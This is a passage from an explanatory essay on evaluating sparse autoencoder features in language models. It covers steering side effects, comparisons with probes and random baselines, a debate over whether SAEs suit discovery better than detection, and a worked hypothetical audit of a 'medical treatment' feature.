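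Correlations in the SAE's training text don't explain the side effects. Raising the correlation between two concepts from 0.1 to 0.9 left average selectivity about the same for ReLU SAEs. The features also don't seem to interact. If one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and another raises them by 0.5, steering with both should raise them by 2.5 without interaction. Sums like this predicted the actual changes with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Each feature's effect is predictable, but it extends to several concepts.

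The high steering strength may cause some of the entanglement, and probes trained on normal activations may be inaccurate on steered ones. The grammar also produces a very narrow range of sentences. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label. For example, adding a feature could make answers both more medical and more negative, and a judge asked only about medicine would give it the top score.

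### Baselines

If a feature passes these tests, simpler methods may pass them too. The obvious comparison for detection is a probe trained on the same labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the 113-task evaluation mentioned earlier, tested SAEs in situations that should favour them, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAEs outperformed ordinary classifiers on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those classifiers gave no consistent improvement. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in new kinds of prompts.

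If a probe detects a concept better than a feature does, the activation vectors contain information about the concept that the feature misses. This counts against calling the feature the model's representation of the concept, though the feature may still be a good detector.

A difference of means, the subtraction that gave the refusal direction, is even simpler, and researchers can steer along the result. These are *AxBench* scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum of 2. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues' reply:

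| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues credit their filter with making SAEs two to three times better at steering. But their unfiltered features already scored much higher than in the original benchmark, and at layer 31 the filter raised the score by only a fifth. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly, while the baselines' averages still include those concepts. These results are good evidence that some SAE features steer better than a typical difference of means, but they don't show that an SAE has such a feature for a concept chosen in advance.

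A single feature should also be compared with the best group of features, since ten features may together do what one can't. If the group clearly does better, the effect should be credited to the group. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions are similar to a probe's often steer about as well, which is what we'd expect if a concept is split across several features.

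Comparing a normally trained SAE with one that uses random directions tests whether the SAE's training mattered. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed. In another, the encoder directions were fixed, and the SAE learned only thresholds and a decoder. They also tried a looser version that let each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher.

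The abstract's claim that these baselines match ordinary SAEs holds mainly for the soft version, which isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length perpendicular to that starting point, enough for a similarity of at least 0.6 with almost any concept direction. The fully random versions did worse at changing one fact inside the model without changing related ones, such as making it place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, against 0.57 to 0.62 with random decoder directions and 0.63 with random encoder directions.

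For detection with a single feature, the random versions came uncomfortably close. With about 225 active features per token, the best feature reached an accuracy of 0.70 in an ordinary SAE and 0.65 in one with random encoder directions, where guessing would give 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few random ones will correlate with almost any concept. A detection score therefore means little until the researcher has run the same search over an equally large random dictionary. (An SAE with a random decoder also reached 0.70, but its encoder, which does the detecting, had trained normally.)

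The last baseline replaces the trained language model with an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, but in the smallest they worked better for the trained model.

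This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn features for individual words. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the descriptions did barely better than chance. Features from random copies also tended to activate on only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A contract-law feature may detect only the words "contract" and "clause" if an SAE trained on a random copy has an equally good counterpart.

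### What are SAEs for?

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but think they concern the wrong task. The results are about detection and steering, where the researcher names a concept in advance and other tools usually work better. Peng and colleagues are interested in discovery, where the researcher has a question and doesn't know which concept will answer it. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks and turned the descriptions of those features into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

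Another example comes from research that used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans the rhyme ahead, and interventions supported that interpretation. Researchers would not have known to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

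They also argue that SAEs should lose at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation vector. That argument is incomplete, since an SAE could lose some information and still make the rest easier for a simple classifier to use. Their explanation for steering is more convincing, which is that developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept is bound to work well.

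Critics also have evidence from tasks that closely resemble discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs for finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which each apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard on the baseline. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of their own negative result.

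Others reply that SAEs can also work for known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, filtered them by output score, and kept the 50 best matches. These came close to LoRA's performance on *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. As with Arad and colleagues' filter, the result covers only selected concepts.

Peng and colleagues seem right that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. For example, a feature labelled "surprise" might predict clicks but fail to activate on half of all surprising headlines. A researcher can have people label the headlines for surprise and test whether surprise predicts clicks, without using the feature again. The result would be a finding about headlines and would not support the claim that this feature is the model's concept of surprise. That claim would still need all the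 tests above.

### An audit of feature 812

Suppose a team wants to claim that feature 812 is the medical-advice concept. They found the feature by comparing 1,000 passages from patient leaflets with 1,000 ordinary web passages. It is active on 82% of the leaflet passages and 3% of the web passages, and its score is higher than any they get after shuffling the labels. So far the claim is a reasonable hypothesis.

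The feature's recall is 80% on new leaflets, but only 35% on replies in health forums and 22% on transcripts of medical consultations. The team had named the feature after medical advice in general, although they had sampled only leaflets.

They next write sentences that use nearly the same words with and without giving advice, and measure how often the feature is active:

| | Advice | No advice |
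|---|---|---|
| **Health** | "Take the tablets with food": 76% | "He took the tablets with food": 70% |
| **Other subjects** | "Change the oil while the engine is warm": 5% | "She changed the oil while the engine was warm": 2% |

A feature for medical advice would be active mainly in the top left cell. Feature 812 is almost equally active on advice and on reports that someone took tablets, so the team changes the label to "medical treatment". Since they chose the new label after seeing these results, they need fresh texts to test it.

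On those texts they run every baseline with the same labelled examples:

| Detector of medical treatment | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.98 |
| Best group of eight features | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 |
| Feature 812 | 0.88 |
| Best feature, SAE trained on a random copy of the model | 0.87 |
| Best feature, SAE with random encoder directions | 0.74 |

Feature 812 easily beats the random encoder, so its result isn't just luck from searching a large dictionary. But the comparison with the random copy weakens the case for crediting it. The copy contains no medical knowledge, yet one of its features does almost as well, presumably because words like "tablets" and "dose" are enough to recognise most of the passages.

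For the intervention, the team asks the model 500 health questions. It recommends a treatment in 64% of its answers, in 62% after they remove feature 812, and in 31% after they remove all eight features in its group. The model seems to use the group, but it doesn't need feature 812. Raising the feature to its natural maximum on unrelated prompts increases mentions of treatment from 3% to 4%, while random directions of the same length give 2% to 5%. At five times the maximum, 40% of answers mention treatment, but many are incoherent and nearly all are unusually formal.

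Finally, they train a second SAE with a different seed and different text. Its closest decoder direction to that of feature 812 has a cosine similarity of only 0.41. Two other features in the second SAE, one for drug names and one for dosage instructions, together cover 85% of the passages that activate feature 812, so it apparently divides the same material differently.

Each failure takes something away from the original sentence:

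| After this test | Strongest wording left |
|---|---|
| Selection | "Feature 812 may be the medical-advice concept." |
| Held-out text | "Feature 812 detects medical advice in patient leaflets." |
| Matched counterexamples | "Feature 812 detects text about medical treatment in patient leaflets, whether or not it gives advice." |
| Baselines | "Feature 812 responds to leaflet text about treatment, perhaps only to its vocabulary." |
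| Intervention | "Feature 812 responds to such text, but we found no effect of its own on the model's answers at natural strengths." |
| Second SAE | "In this SAE, one of several features that respond to such text is feature 812. Another SAE divides them differently." |

If the feature had passed every test, the team could have written that it detects medical advice in the kinds of text they tried, and that it affects whether this model gives such advice. To call it "the" medical-advice concept, they would also have had to show that no other feature or group of features does the same thing.
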